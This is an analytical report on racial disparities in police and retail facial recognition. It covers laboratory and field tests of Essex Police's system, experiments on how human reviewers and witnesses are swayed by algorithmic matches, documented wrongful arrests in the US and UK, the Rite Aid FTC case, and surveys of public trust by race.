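Essex uses a threshold of 55. NPL calls the system equitable at that setting because the differences in false alerts between groups are not statistically significant, but it also says there were too few alerts to reveal a difference. There were only seven, involving a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. Judging from the rates, the woman triggered five of them, on half of her ten walks. She may resemble someone on the watchlist. At thresholds of 50 and below, there were enough alerts, and the differences were significant. It would be surprising if a bias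 that is clear at 50 disappeared at 55, but this test was too small to show whether it did.

NPL also considers how much a difference matters in practice. National police guidance suggests that fewer than 1 in 1,000 passers-by should trigger a false alert. With a threshold of 50 and a watchlist of 18,000, NPL expects about 1 in 375 Black women to trigger one, and calls the system not equitable. With a watchlist of 1,800, the rate would be about 1 in 3,700, and NPL calls the same software at the same threshold equitable. The ratio between the groups is the same in both cases. An agency that reports that its system "is equitable" may therefore mean that there was no detectable gap or that the gap affected very few people.

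Essex Police also commissioned University of Cambridge researchers to test the force's own cameras in Chelmsford. During real deployments, 188 actors walked past marked police vans. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7 percent of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, compared with 89 percent in NPL's test at the same threshold.

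The cause of this difference is unclear. NPL used video from other forces' cameras, shot on bright days. Its hit rate still varied from 84 to 93 percent between deployments, so conditions matter, but not enough to explain a fall to 51 percent. The *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (ecda, 2025) record that Essex's ethics advisers urged the force to bring the two teams together to find out why their results differed. A force that relied only on NPL's figure could greatly overestimate how many wanted people its own vans would find.

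The Cambridge system was significantly more likely to recognise Black people on the watchlist than people of other ethnic groups, and men than women. NPL found a similar but non-significant pattern, with hit rates of 94 percent for Black men and 86 percent for white men. More of NPL's Black volunteers also came on the day when the system worked best. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that a wanted person who walks past the cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black. If equal numbers of Black and white offenders passed the vans, the police would stop more of the Black ones.

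False matches were rare in the Cambridge experiment, but four of the six people affected were Black, in a sample that was about a quarter Black. If race made no difference, at least four of the six would be Black about 4 percent of the time. The Cambridge report describes chance alone as an unlikely explanation. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) nevertheless states that neither study found evidence that the algorithm "disproportionately or excessively" misidentifies people. It is fair to say that so few false matches were not excessive, but the denial of any evidence of disproportionate errors is not a fair summary of the Cambridge result, or of NPL's results at lower thresholds.

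**The choice of threshold.** Essex had earlier said that it would set its system "at 0.6 or above" to treat groups equally. Big Brother Watch noticed that this figure came from NPL's test of NEC's software. Each developer has its own scale for scores, so the figure was meaningless for Corsight's software.

The force stopped its deployments after receiving the Cambridge results. The last was in August 2025. It asked its supplier to improve the software, waited for NPL's report, and then consulted Paul Taylor, the national police scientific adviser. Taylor advised against setting the threshold below 50 unless the need was exceptional, and against setting it above 55 because the system would miss more dangerous offenders. At 51, the system would find 1.7 percent more people, but Taylor thought this was not necessarily worth a rise of 0.23 percentage points in false alarms. That rise appears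 to be for NPL's watchlist of 180,000, and would be about a hundred times smaller with 1,800 photographs. Essex kept its threshold at 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026.

Essex has also published totals from real use. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) lists 76 deployments that scanned 2,586,230 faces and led to 350 correct alerts, 4 false ones and 120 arrests. *Police tweak 'biased' facial recognition software* (Woodward) reports that Cambridge researchers examined over 40 of these deployments and found 123 interventions, 48 arrests and one confirmed mistaken intervention.

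Essex's rate of one known false alert for about every 650,000 faces is far below the national limit, and below the rate of 1 in 57,000 that NPL expected for a watchlist of 1,800. This may be because Essex uses smaller watchlists. Its cameras may also capture many faces too poorly for the system to match them with anyone, which would fit the low hit rate in Chelmsford. The force blamed most of its false alerts on poor photographs in the watchlist, and says the system now rejects such photographs.

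In the first 22 deployments after the restart, the system scanned 353,000 faces and produced no false matches, according to a company announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. That is encouraging but shows little about whether the updated software is better, because the earlier rate would have produced only about half a false alert, on average, in that many faces.

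Essex also says its past deployments show no disparity between groups after an alert, a stop or an arrest. But it does not routinely record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, and its published totals give no racial breakdown of the faces scanned. Without those numbers, nobody can compare the false alert rates for Black and white passers-by in Essex.

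## Experiments on the people who check a match

Agencies often respond to concerns about false matches by saying, as the Home Office did, that a person checks every result. Researchers have tested how well people do this by asking volunteers to match photographs of strangers. The volunteers made many mistakes, and a computer's answer could influence theirs. Most had no training, so the results apply better to ordinary officers than to forensic examiners.

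### How well people match strangers

People are excellent at recognising faces they know but much worse at deciding whether two photographs show the same stranger. Dooley, Downing and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition*, gave the same questions to 545 adults in the United States and to several algorithms. Some questions showed two photographs and asked whether they were of the same person. Others showed one photograph and asked which of nine more showed the same person, where all nine people shared that person's sex and skin type. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

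| Face in the question | People, two photos | People, nine photos | Research algorithms, two photos | Research algorithms, nine photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 73.4 | 55.5 | 92.0 | 89.9 |
| Darker-skinned men | 80.1 | 73.1 | 94.7 | 94.1 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 78.7 | 67.2 | 94.9 | 91.3 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 83.1 | 78.3 | 94.9 | 94.7 |

Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time with two photographs and 11 percent with nine. Participants did worst on darker-skinned women, as did software in several tests. The photographs showed celebrities, so part of this gap may come from participants recognising more of the lighter-skinned men. The percentages combine false matches with missed ones.

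Dooley and colleagues concluded that people and the research algorithms were biased to a similar degree. With two photographs, the odds of a correct answer were 1.33 to 1.46 times as high for male faces as for female faces when people answered, and 1.02 to 1.61 times as high when algorithms did. The algorithms' range is so wide that their gap could be almost nothing or larger than people's. The gap between the best and worst groups was larger for people (9.7 percentage points against 2.9) because they made far more errors overall. Amazon's and Megvii's products made too few errors to compare groups.

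*Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification* (Jeckeln, Marquis and colleagues, 2023) tested 54 Black and 51 white participants on 20 pairs of photographs, half of Black people and half of white people. The researchers chose pairs that both people and an older algorithm had found hard. Participants did only slightly better than guessing, with median scores of 0.60 to 0.67 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Systems from Idemia and ROC made no errors. But an open-source algorithm scored 1.00 on the white faces and 0.72 on the Black ones, so a reviewer might still help with weaker software.

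People also vary widely in how accurately they check matches. UNSW (2018), an Australian university, reported a study in which individual accuracy ranged from about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing, to 100 percent in every group of participants. An agency's promise of human review therefore offers little assurance unless the agency also tests its reviewers.

### Whether people do worse across race

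Psychologists have long found that people are relatively better at recognising faces of their own race. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* defines this cross-race effect as an interaction between the viewer's race and the race of the face, so how hard a group's faces are to recognise depends partly on the viewer's race. The usual explanation is that people learn to notice the features that distinguish the faces they see most often. Even super-recognisers, who have an exceptional memory for faces, show the effect, according to Nautilus' *Human Super Recognizers See Faces Better Than AI*.

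In Dooley and colleagues' test, participants had only a small advantage with faces that matched their own skin type, doing about 1 percent better with two photographs and 4.5 percent better with nine. The difference between lighter and darker faces was larger. With two photographs, participants were correct for 80.9 percent of lighter faces and 76.7 percent of darker ones, and with nine, for 72.7 and 64.2 percent. Judging from this test, matching reviewers to the suspect's race would help a little but would not remove the gap.

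Jeckeln and colleagues found no significant cross-race effect, but they had chosen the 20 pairs so that both groups of participants would find them about equally hard, whichever race the faces were. This made the comparison with algorithms fairer, but it means the result cannot show that the effect is absent.

A much larger study, *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, February 2026), compared the judgments of about 4,000 people with those of commercial and open-source algorithms. According to the Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, people's accuracy depended on their own race, the race of the face and their natural skill. People and algorithms usually agreed about which faces looked alike, and skilled people agreed with the algorithms at least 15 percent more often than others did.

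This agreement makes human review a weaker safeguard. A reviewer can correct an algorithm's mistake only by noticing a difference that the algorithm did not detect, and a stranger whom the software rates as similar to the suspect will often look similar to a person too. Using more skilled reviewers may not fully solve this problem, because their judgments of similarity are closer to the algorithm's.

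### How the computer's answer sways the reviewer

In most agencies the reviewer already knows that the software has suggested a match. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested the effect of this knowledge on 376 volunteers in Maryland. They later excluded 33 for misjudging photographs of celebrities. The volunteers rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certain they were different people to certain they were the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or from another human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels carried no real information.

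| Label | Strangers judged to be the same person | True matches judged to be the same person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |

The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before calling two faces a match, much as an operator changes a system's threshold. They did not make volunteers measurably worse at telling faces apart. The average shift was 0.39 of a step on the rating scale, and it was similar for volunteers of different races. Howard and colleagues describe the change as a full step, but that was true only near the middle of the scale, where someone might move from "not sure" to "somewhat certain".

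Eighteen percent of volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify someone, while 8 percent distrusted a computer's. Yet labels from people and computers swayed them equally, so what people say about trusting a computer may not predict how they use its answers. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* gives some evidence that trust does matter, since people in its experiments who trusted automation more also improved more when an accurate system helped them.

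In Howard and colleagues' experiment, volunteers rejected three-quarters of the false matches even when shown a "same person" label, so review removed most of these errors. Privacy SOS, a campaign site, therefore went too far when it wrote that the experiment showed police claims about mere "investigative leads" to be "flat out wrong". But the volunteers also failed to accept 28 percent of the true matches. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, likewise found that people overruled many of the software's correct decisions. In the experiments on trust, the average person with the software's help still did worse than the software alone, though a skilled subgroup did better.

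*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which participants followed a fictitious algorithm's labels despite instructions to ignore them. As the paper's title indicates, people rely on the machine more when they have to hurry, as border officers often do.

**Scores and criminal records.** People who review a police search may see a confidence score or criminal record alongside a suggested match. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes a Towson University experiment in which 149 online participants reviewed two simulated searches. Each search showed a real surveillance image of a suspect beside three candidates, none of whom was the suspect. In one search, the candidates were randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the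 other, they were randomly assigned biographies: one had convictions for similar crimes, one was in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the military.

The scores changed how similar the faces seemed. Participants gave the candidate with a score of 98 an average similarity rating of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for the one with a score of 84. But the scores didn't affect whom participants finally chose, as each candidate received about a third of the choices. The biographies did affect the final choice. Of the 84 people who chose someone in the search with biographies, 51.2 percent chose the man with similar past crimes, 26.2 percent the man who was in prison and 22.6 percent the veteran, whereas each would have received about 33 percent without any influence.

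The experiment cannot show why only the biographies changed people's choices. A criminal record may be more persuasive than a number, or people may be easier to sway when they judge faces of another race. The faces in the search with biographies were all Black, those in the search with scores were all white, and 69 percent of the participants were white. If police databases hold criminal records for a larger share of Black people than of white people, showing those records to reviewers could create a racial gap even with a perfectly fair algorithm.

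Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding scores and personal histories until the reviewer has recorded a decision, shuffling the candidates, and having a second person check the result without knowing the first reviewer's answer. Independent judgments seem to help, since the most accurate method in the study UNSW reported was to combine one examiner's answer with the best algorithm's.

### Why a search makes the task harder

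An impostor at a passport gate usually has to use whatever passport is available, and its owner may look only roughly similar. When police search for someone who is not in the gallery, the top candidate is the stranger whose face the algorithm scores as most similar to the suspect's, perhaps out of millions. A reviewer will find these two faces far harder to tell apart than a random pair.

Even professionals find it hard to check a match. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which facial examiners looked for a person among the eight most similar passport photographs from a gallery of over a million. They were right about 70 percent of the time. In another experiment, examiners who saw longer lists of candidates, up to 100 faces, found the right person less often and chose the wrong person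 more often.

More accurate software can make the reviewer's job even harder. In a 2024 experiment, people did worse when the candidates came from a newer, more accurate algorithm, because the wrong candidates looked more like the suspect. A stricter threshold may cause the same problem, because it removes the false matches that are easiest to spot. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports that reviewers' success depends on both the algorithm and its security setting. An agency therefore can't assume that reviewers who did well with one system will do well with another.

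After a search, police may show the candidate's photograph to a witness. Argueta and colleagues tested whether a larger gallery makes the witness more likely to choose wrongly. They used mugshots of Black men and recruited 104 University of Notre Dame students to act as witnesses. Each student learned a "culprit's" face by sorting photographs of him from photographs of other men. After a short break, the student viewed a lineup of six photographs, one at a time, and could choose one or none.

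Some lineups included the culprit. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the most similar stranger an algorithm could find in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs. All the lineups for a given culprit used the same five other men, called fillers.

| Gallery | Look-alike's average similarity to the culprit | Students who chose the look-alike | Students who chose a filler |
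|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.18 | 8.2% | 32.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 8.7% | 34.1% |
| 24,000 | 0.41 | 20.2% | 42.3% |

When the search used either of the two smaller galleries, witnesses chose the innocent look-alike only slightly more often than an average filler. With the largest gallery, they chose him more than twice as often as an average filler. A lineup is supposed to protect an innocent suspect by surrounding him with plausible alternatives, but here the search had selected him because he resembled the culprit. The witness's choice is much weaker evidence than it seems, because it partly repeats the comparison the software already made.

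The size of the effect is uncertain. The 20.2 percent is 21 choices among 104 lineups, with only six culprits, so one or two unusually close look-alikes could have had a large influence. Argueta and colleagues also report that larger galleries made students more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence is weaker. Average confidence was 5.8 out of 10 for the smallest gallery, 5.4 for the middle one and 6.2 for the largest, and only the last two differed significantly. These averages include students who chose a filler.

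Real galleries are far larger than those in the experiments. In one case that ended in a wrongful arrest, police searched about 49 million photographs, and the reviewer received a list of 243 candidates. Since 2026, Indiana has barred police from holding a lineup after a face recognition search unless they have other evidence against the suspect.

### What review does to racial differences

The number of false matches left after review is the number the algorithm produces multiplied by the share that reviewers wrongly accept. In the earlier watchlist example, a live system gave about 1 false alert in group A and 10 in group B. If reviewers wrongly accept a quarter of the false alerts in each group, as Howard and colleagues' volunteers did with the "same person" label, an average of 0.25 remain in group A and 2.5 in group B. Review cuts the gap from 9 false matches to about 2, but group B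 still has ten times as many as group A.

To remove the gap, reviewers would have to accept only 2.5 percent of the false alerts in group B while accepting 25 percent in group A. None of these experiments suggests that people are that much better at judging the faces that algorithms confuse most. Dooley and colleagues instead found that people made more errors with darker-skinned faces and with women. If reviewers accepted 35 percent of the false alerts in group B, the ratio would rise from 10 to 14.

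A gallery that overrepresents Black men can widen the gap further, because an innocent Black man the search returns is more likely to closely resemble the culprit. Both reviewers and witnesses then find him harder to rule out. The lineup experiment doesn't test this directly, because it used only Black men's faces and did not record the students' race.

Human review therefore probably reduces false matches in every group, but is likely to preserve or worsen the ratio between groups. This conclusion is less certain for trained examiners. Stewart and Kukucka cite evidence that professionals are more cautious than novices about declaring a match, which should protect innocent people. They also cite an experiment in which professional fingerprint examiners favoured whichever print came first in a shuffled list, so expertise does not prevent bias. Many users are not experts. A 2023 federal audit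 found that only 5 percent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained users at seven US agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

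## Wrongful arrests and other records of use

American police have wrongly arrested at least 16 publicly named people after a face recognition search suggested them as suspects. Yu and Wessler listed 14 of them for the ACLU in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* in spring 2026.

| Person | Place | Date of arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey | February 2019 |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit | July 2019 |
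| Robert Williams | Detroit | January 2020 |
| Kimberlee Williams | Oklahoma, on Maryland warrants | June 2021 |
| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis | August 2021 |
| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland | March 2022 |
| Randal Quran Reid | Georgia, on a Louisiana warrant | November 2022 |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | February 2023 |
| Jason Killinger | Reno, Nevada | September 2023 |
| Robert Dillon | Florida | August 2024 |
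| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix | October 2024 |
| Trevis Williams | New York City | April 2025 |
| Angela Lipps | Tennessee, on a North Dakota warrant | July 2025 |
| Beau Burgess | Orlando | August 2025 |

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, also lists Jason Vernau. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a sixteenth person, Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in 2024 in a Kentucky check fraud case.

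Eleven of the 14 people on the ACLU's list are men and three are women. At least eight are Black, including all three from Detroit, and at least two are white.

Older sources give lower totals. The ACLU counted at least seven cases in 2024, nearly all involving Black people. The Washington Post had found at least eight by January 2025, according to OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists still gave "at least nine" as of March 2026, although every arrest in the table had happened by then. Cases can take years to emerge, and Kimberlee Williams was added to the list almost five years after her arrest. The arrests have occurred at a fairly steady rate of one to three a year, so the rising total doesn't show that they are becoming more common.

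### How false matches became arrests

**Robert Williams.** According to the lawsuit Williams later brought, a man stole watches from a Detroit shop in 2018, and the police had a still from the shop's security video. The Federation of American Scientists prints the still beside Williams's photo and comments that a person would struggle to tell whether they show the same man. The image was too poor for a reliable search, but the state police ran one anyway. The software returned Williams as a candidate, and an analyst passed his name on as a lead.

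The detective could have checked where Williams was at the time of the theft. Instead, the police showed his photo and five others to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the video. The contractor picked Williams, and officers arrested him in front of his family.

**Porcha Woodruff.** In 2023, Detroit police were looking for a woman involved in a robbery and carjacking. The software matched her image to an old arrest photo of Woodruff, and the victim then picked Woodruff from a lineup. Officers arrested Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant and held her for 11 hours. The woman in the surveillance video was not pregnant. Investigators could have noticed this difference, though a reviewer comparing only faces could not.

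**Kimberlee Williams.** Yu and Wessler describe a case in which the detectives did not know who had run the face recognition search. In late 2019 and early 2020, a woman impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent her picture to Crimedex, an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a search and replied with the name and photo of Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland.

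The investigator told police in the first county that the name came from face recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that someone had "recognized" Williams as a suspect in the first county's case, so an unexplained search result now looked like another police force's finding. The detectives compared the photos and thought they looked similar, but they did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland or follow up another name that appeared on a fraudulent check. According to Yu and Wessler, the detectives also did not tell the court about the face recognition search when they applied for a warrant. Williams spent six months in jail.

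In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, 50, at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for bank fraud in a state she had never visited. She spent nearly six months in jail and lost her home. McConvey (2026) reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* that she alleges the police treated the facial recognition match as enough to arrest her, without any supporting evidence. The Fargo police deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026).

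In at least seven of the known cases, the police went straight from the facial recognition search to a photo lineup. The lineup experiment by Argueta and colleagues suggests that a lineup is weak confirmation of a match. Police also missed obvious physical differences. Michael Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the police were looking for.

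### Why the list gives no error rate

The list shows that a false match can lead to months in jail, and it identifies the safeguards that failed. It cannot show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many searches American police run or how many false matches go unnoticed. According to an AI Incident Database entry based on the Washington Post's investigation, police often did not tell defendants that they had used face recognition, so defendants who never found out could not blame it for their arrests. Some innocent people may also have pleaded guilty, and cases in which police question a wrongly matched person and then let them go rarely become public.

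Unusually, Detroit publishes the number of facial recognition searches its police run. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* gives 136 for 2021, the busiest year, and 100 for 2023, one of which led to Woodruff's arrest. If the police ran at most 136 searches a year from 2019 to 2023, there was at least one known wrongful arrest for every 230 searches or so. That is a very high rate for such a serious error. But Detroit attracts attention because of these arrests, so its rate is probably not typical.

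New York police made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in their first five years of using it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The ACLU's list has only one wrongful arrest there, from a later year. These figures are weak evidence that New York has a far better record unless someone checks how many of the 2,878 people were guilty. The total also has no breakdown by race, so it cannot show whether mistaken arrests were more common among Black or Latino New Yorkers.

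The racial make-up of the list is hard to interpret for similar reasons. The lawyers and journalists who find the cases may look harder for some kinds of victim than for others. By September 2023, Black plaintiffs had brought a series of lawsuits over false matches (Thanawala, 2023, *AI facial recognition tech leads to wave of lawsuits from Black plaintiffs*). Publicity about these lawsuits may have made later Black victims more likely to suspect face recognition. Police may also search more often for Black suspects. Given the laboratory results on false matches, we would expect the high share of Black people on the list, but the list alone cannot show that the algorithms are the cause.

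### Britain's searches and the arrest of Alvi Choudhury

*The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) describes the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old British Asian software engineer, at his home in Southampton in January 2026. Thames Valley Police were investigating a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away, and a face recognition search had returned a custody photo of Choudhury. He says police took the photo in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out and they mistook him for a suspect. They released him without charge but kept the photo.

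Choudhury was working at the time of the burglary and had never been to Milton Keynes. He spent 10 hours in a cell before anyone interviewed him. When he asked whether the suspect in the picture looked anything like him, the officers laughed at how little the two men resembled each other.

Thames Valley Police later wrote to Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". But the force denied racial profiling, saying that officers had compared the images themselves before the arrest. This is a poor defence, since the comparison was supposed to catch the mistake. Bias in the algorithm plausibly contributed, given the higher false positive rates for Asian people in the British laboratory tests, but a single case cannot prove it.

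In November 2025, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man they had wrongly arrested. The software had ranked him 32nd among possible matches for a stalking suspect, so a misleadingly high rank is unlikely to explain the arrest. As of that month, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. The South Wales search may have used a different system, but the case is a reason not to treat the lack of reports as evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

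**The inspectors' report.** HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, published a report on retrospective facial recognition (RFR) on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) quotes its finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some made too few further enquiries before acting on a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. Users had also uploaded images that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors confirmed that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

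British police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 percent (about 216,000) returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), which cites the inspectorate. The figures do not show how many of those searches found the right person. The share is higher than the 56 percent recorded before police chiefs briefly tightened the threshold in 2024. This suggests that forces are still using a loose threshold, though the two figures may not cover the same searches.

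The government had asked the inspectors to examine whether the algorithm's bias had affected anyone, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The inspectors found that police did not always log their searches, which makes this hard to answer and means a person can become a suspect without any record of why. The data protection regulator had reported related problems in August, finding that police followed the rules less well in retrospective searches than in live face recognition (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*).

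Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that the police remained committed to "ethical, proportionate and responsible use". Pete Fussey, the former police adviser, pointed out that meaningful human scrutiny is a legal requirement and that the report describes investigators who accepted the computer's suggestions without further checks.

### Whom the police search for, and whose photos they hold

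Choudhury was in the gallery only because police had wrongly suspected him once before. In 2012 a British judge ruled that police were unlawfully keeping photos of people they had released without charge, but in 2021 the biometrics commissioner found that forces still kept most custody photos indefinitely. Wilding and Milmo report in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the national database includes many people who were never charged. If police arrest innocent people from one group more often, members of that group are more likely to appear in later searches.

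This made-up example shows how the gallery, the searches and the algorithm combine. A city has 100,000 Black and 300,000 white residents, and its police hold 20,000 photos of people from each group. For simplicity, false matches occur only within a group.

| | Black residents | White residents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a photo in the gallery | 20% | 6.7% | 3 |
| Searches for suspects from the group | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 |
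| False match rate | 5 in a million | 1 in a million | 5 |
| Expected false matches per 1,000 residents | 2.0 | 0.07 | 30 |

The three ratios multiply, so even if the police bought an algorithm with equal false match rates, Black residents would still be six times as likely to be falsely matched. The police could remove the first ratio by searching a gallery that covers nearly everyone, such as driving licence photos, but this would expose many more innocent people to false matches. A bill before the British parliament in April 2026 would have allowed searches of the driving licence database.

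Records of who is searched for are rare. One exception comes from South Wales, where officers can photograph someone on the street and run a search on the spot. In 2025, 24 percent of the people they selected were from ethnic minorities, compared with about 7 percent of the local population, according to Bot Mutiny. Relative to population, officers chose people from ethnic minorities about four times as often as white people. People from ethnic minorities therefore have more chances to experience an error, though the figures don't prove that officers chose unfairly, because the people they meet on the street may not match the resident population.

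Immigration enforcement raises the same issue for Latino people in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses face recognition to identify people and determine their immigration status, and that a wrong match could lead agents to detain or deport an American citizen. The organization gives no figures by race or ethnicity. To estimate the risk for Latino citizens, researchers would need to know whom agents scan and how often the result is wrong. Whom agents scan may matter more than the algorithm, because people they never scan cannot get a false match.

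**Police use and arrest rates.** *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (2022), by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, compared arrests in American cities where police did and did not use face recognition. The gap between Black and white arrest rates was wider in cities where police used it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that training data with too few Black faces, officers' own biases and their placing too much trust in the software may all contribute.

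The result is a correlation across cities, and the researchers did not assign the technology at random. Police forces that buy face recognition may already differ in size, budget and how heavily they police Black neighbourhoods. Statistical adjustment can account only for measured differences. If police mainly search mugshots, correct matches could also widen the gap, because the software can find only people police have arrested before.

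Face recognition also probably produces too few arrests to change a city's overall rates. Detroit's police ran at most 136 searches in a year. New York's 2,878 arrests involving face recognition average fewer than 600 a year, in a city where police made hundreds of thousands of arrests annually. Even if all of those people had been Black and innocent, the citywide racial gap would have barely changed. The study is therefore better evidence about the kind of police force that adopts face recognition than about the harm done by false matches.

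### False alerts at Rite Aid

The best official finding on racial differences in actual use comes from shops. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from October 2012 to July 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters, according to the AI Incident Database's *Facial recognition systems*. The system alerted staff when a customer's face matched someone on the watchlist. Because of false matches, staff confronted customers, told some to leave and searched an 11-year-old girl.

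The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, found that Rite Aid's face recognition system had higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. It also found that Rite Aid had introduced the system without proper safeguards. In a settlement announced in December 2023, the FTC banned the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

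Rite Aid had also installed the system mainly in neighbourhoods with large non-white populations. Customers there were therefore more likely to be scanned, and more likely to set off a false alert when they were. These two disadvantages multiply, as in the police example.

The FTC compared stores, so its findings do not give a false positive rate for Black or Asian shoppers themselves. Poor watchlist photos or worse cameras in some stores could have caused part of the gap, and the Federation of American Scientists blames low-quality images and poor staff training for many of the errors. But a shopper wrongly accused of theft suffers the same harm whether the algorithm or the camera caused the error, and Rite Aid was responsible for both.

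### The police reply

Police argue that the technology solves crimes and that the harm comes from officers who misuse it. The Federation of American Scientists reports that police in New Delhi used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and that the FBI and an American child protection charity used it to identify or arrest 68 trafficking suspects in 2023. According to the Home Office's *Police use of Facial Recognition* (2023), police can identify a suspect in minutes instead of about 14 days.

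Face recognition can also help clear suspects. In Florida, lawyers for Andrew Conlyn used Clearview AI to find a witness to a fatal car crash, and prosecutors dropped the charge against him in 2022. Like the list of wrongful arrests, this case does not show how often such things happen. A fair comparison would also include the mistakes police make without the software, since eyewitnesses misidentify people too. An accurate search could spare some innocent suspects even while it endangers others, but no totals exist to show how many fall into each group.

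The argument about misuse is largely correct about the known arrests. In nearly all of them, a simple check of the suspect's location, height or tattoos would have exposed the error. In November 2026, a federal judge allowed Osorio's lawsuit to proceed and ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

However, good written rules have not prevented these failures. According to Osorio's complaint, his local force already treated matches only as leads. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites the Washington Post's finding that officers often ignore such rules and arrest the most likely match without investigating. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, October 2026) reported the same mistake in Florida. Poor procedure also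 does not explain why the software suggested these particular people, and any racial gap in false matches would remain even if officers were equally careless with everyone.

Detroit has gone further than most cities in limiting police use of face recognition. Under the 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, its police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup. Searches have fallen by 91 percent since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). The ACLU's list has no Detroit arrest after Woodruff's. The new rule may have helped, but with only about nine searches a year, another wrongful arrest would have been unlikely even under the old rule.

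## Surveys of trust among Black, Latino and white people

In the United States, Black adults have less trust than white adults in police use of face recognition. Latino adults fall between the two on some questions and answer much like white adults on others. The gap between Black and white adults depends heavily on the question and is widest when people predict how the police will behave.

### The 2019 baseline

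In June 2019 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 4,272 adults how much they trusted different groups to use face recognition responsibly. *More Than Half of U.S. Adults Trust Law Enforcement* (Smith, 2019) reports that 56 percent trusted law enforcement agencies somewhat or a great deal. The figure was 61 percent among white adults, 56 percent among Hispanic adults (Pew's term for Latino people) and 43 percent among Black adults.

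Pew did not ask this question of people who had heard nothing about facial recognition, but it included them in the total when calculating these percentages. They made up twice as large a share of Black adults as of white adults. The last row of the table excludes them.

| | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,998 | 319 | 287 |
| Trust police to use it responsibly | 61% | 56% | 43% |
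| Had heard nothing about the technology | 11% | 16% | 22% |
| Trust police, among those who had heard of it | 69% | 67% | 55% |

Among people who have heard of the technology, the gap between Black and white adults shrinks from 18 points to about 13, and the gap between Latino and white adults nearly disappears. The remaining Black–white gap is too large to be due to chance.

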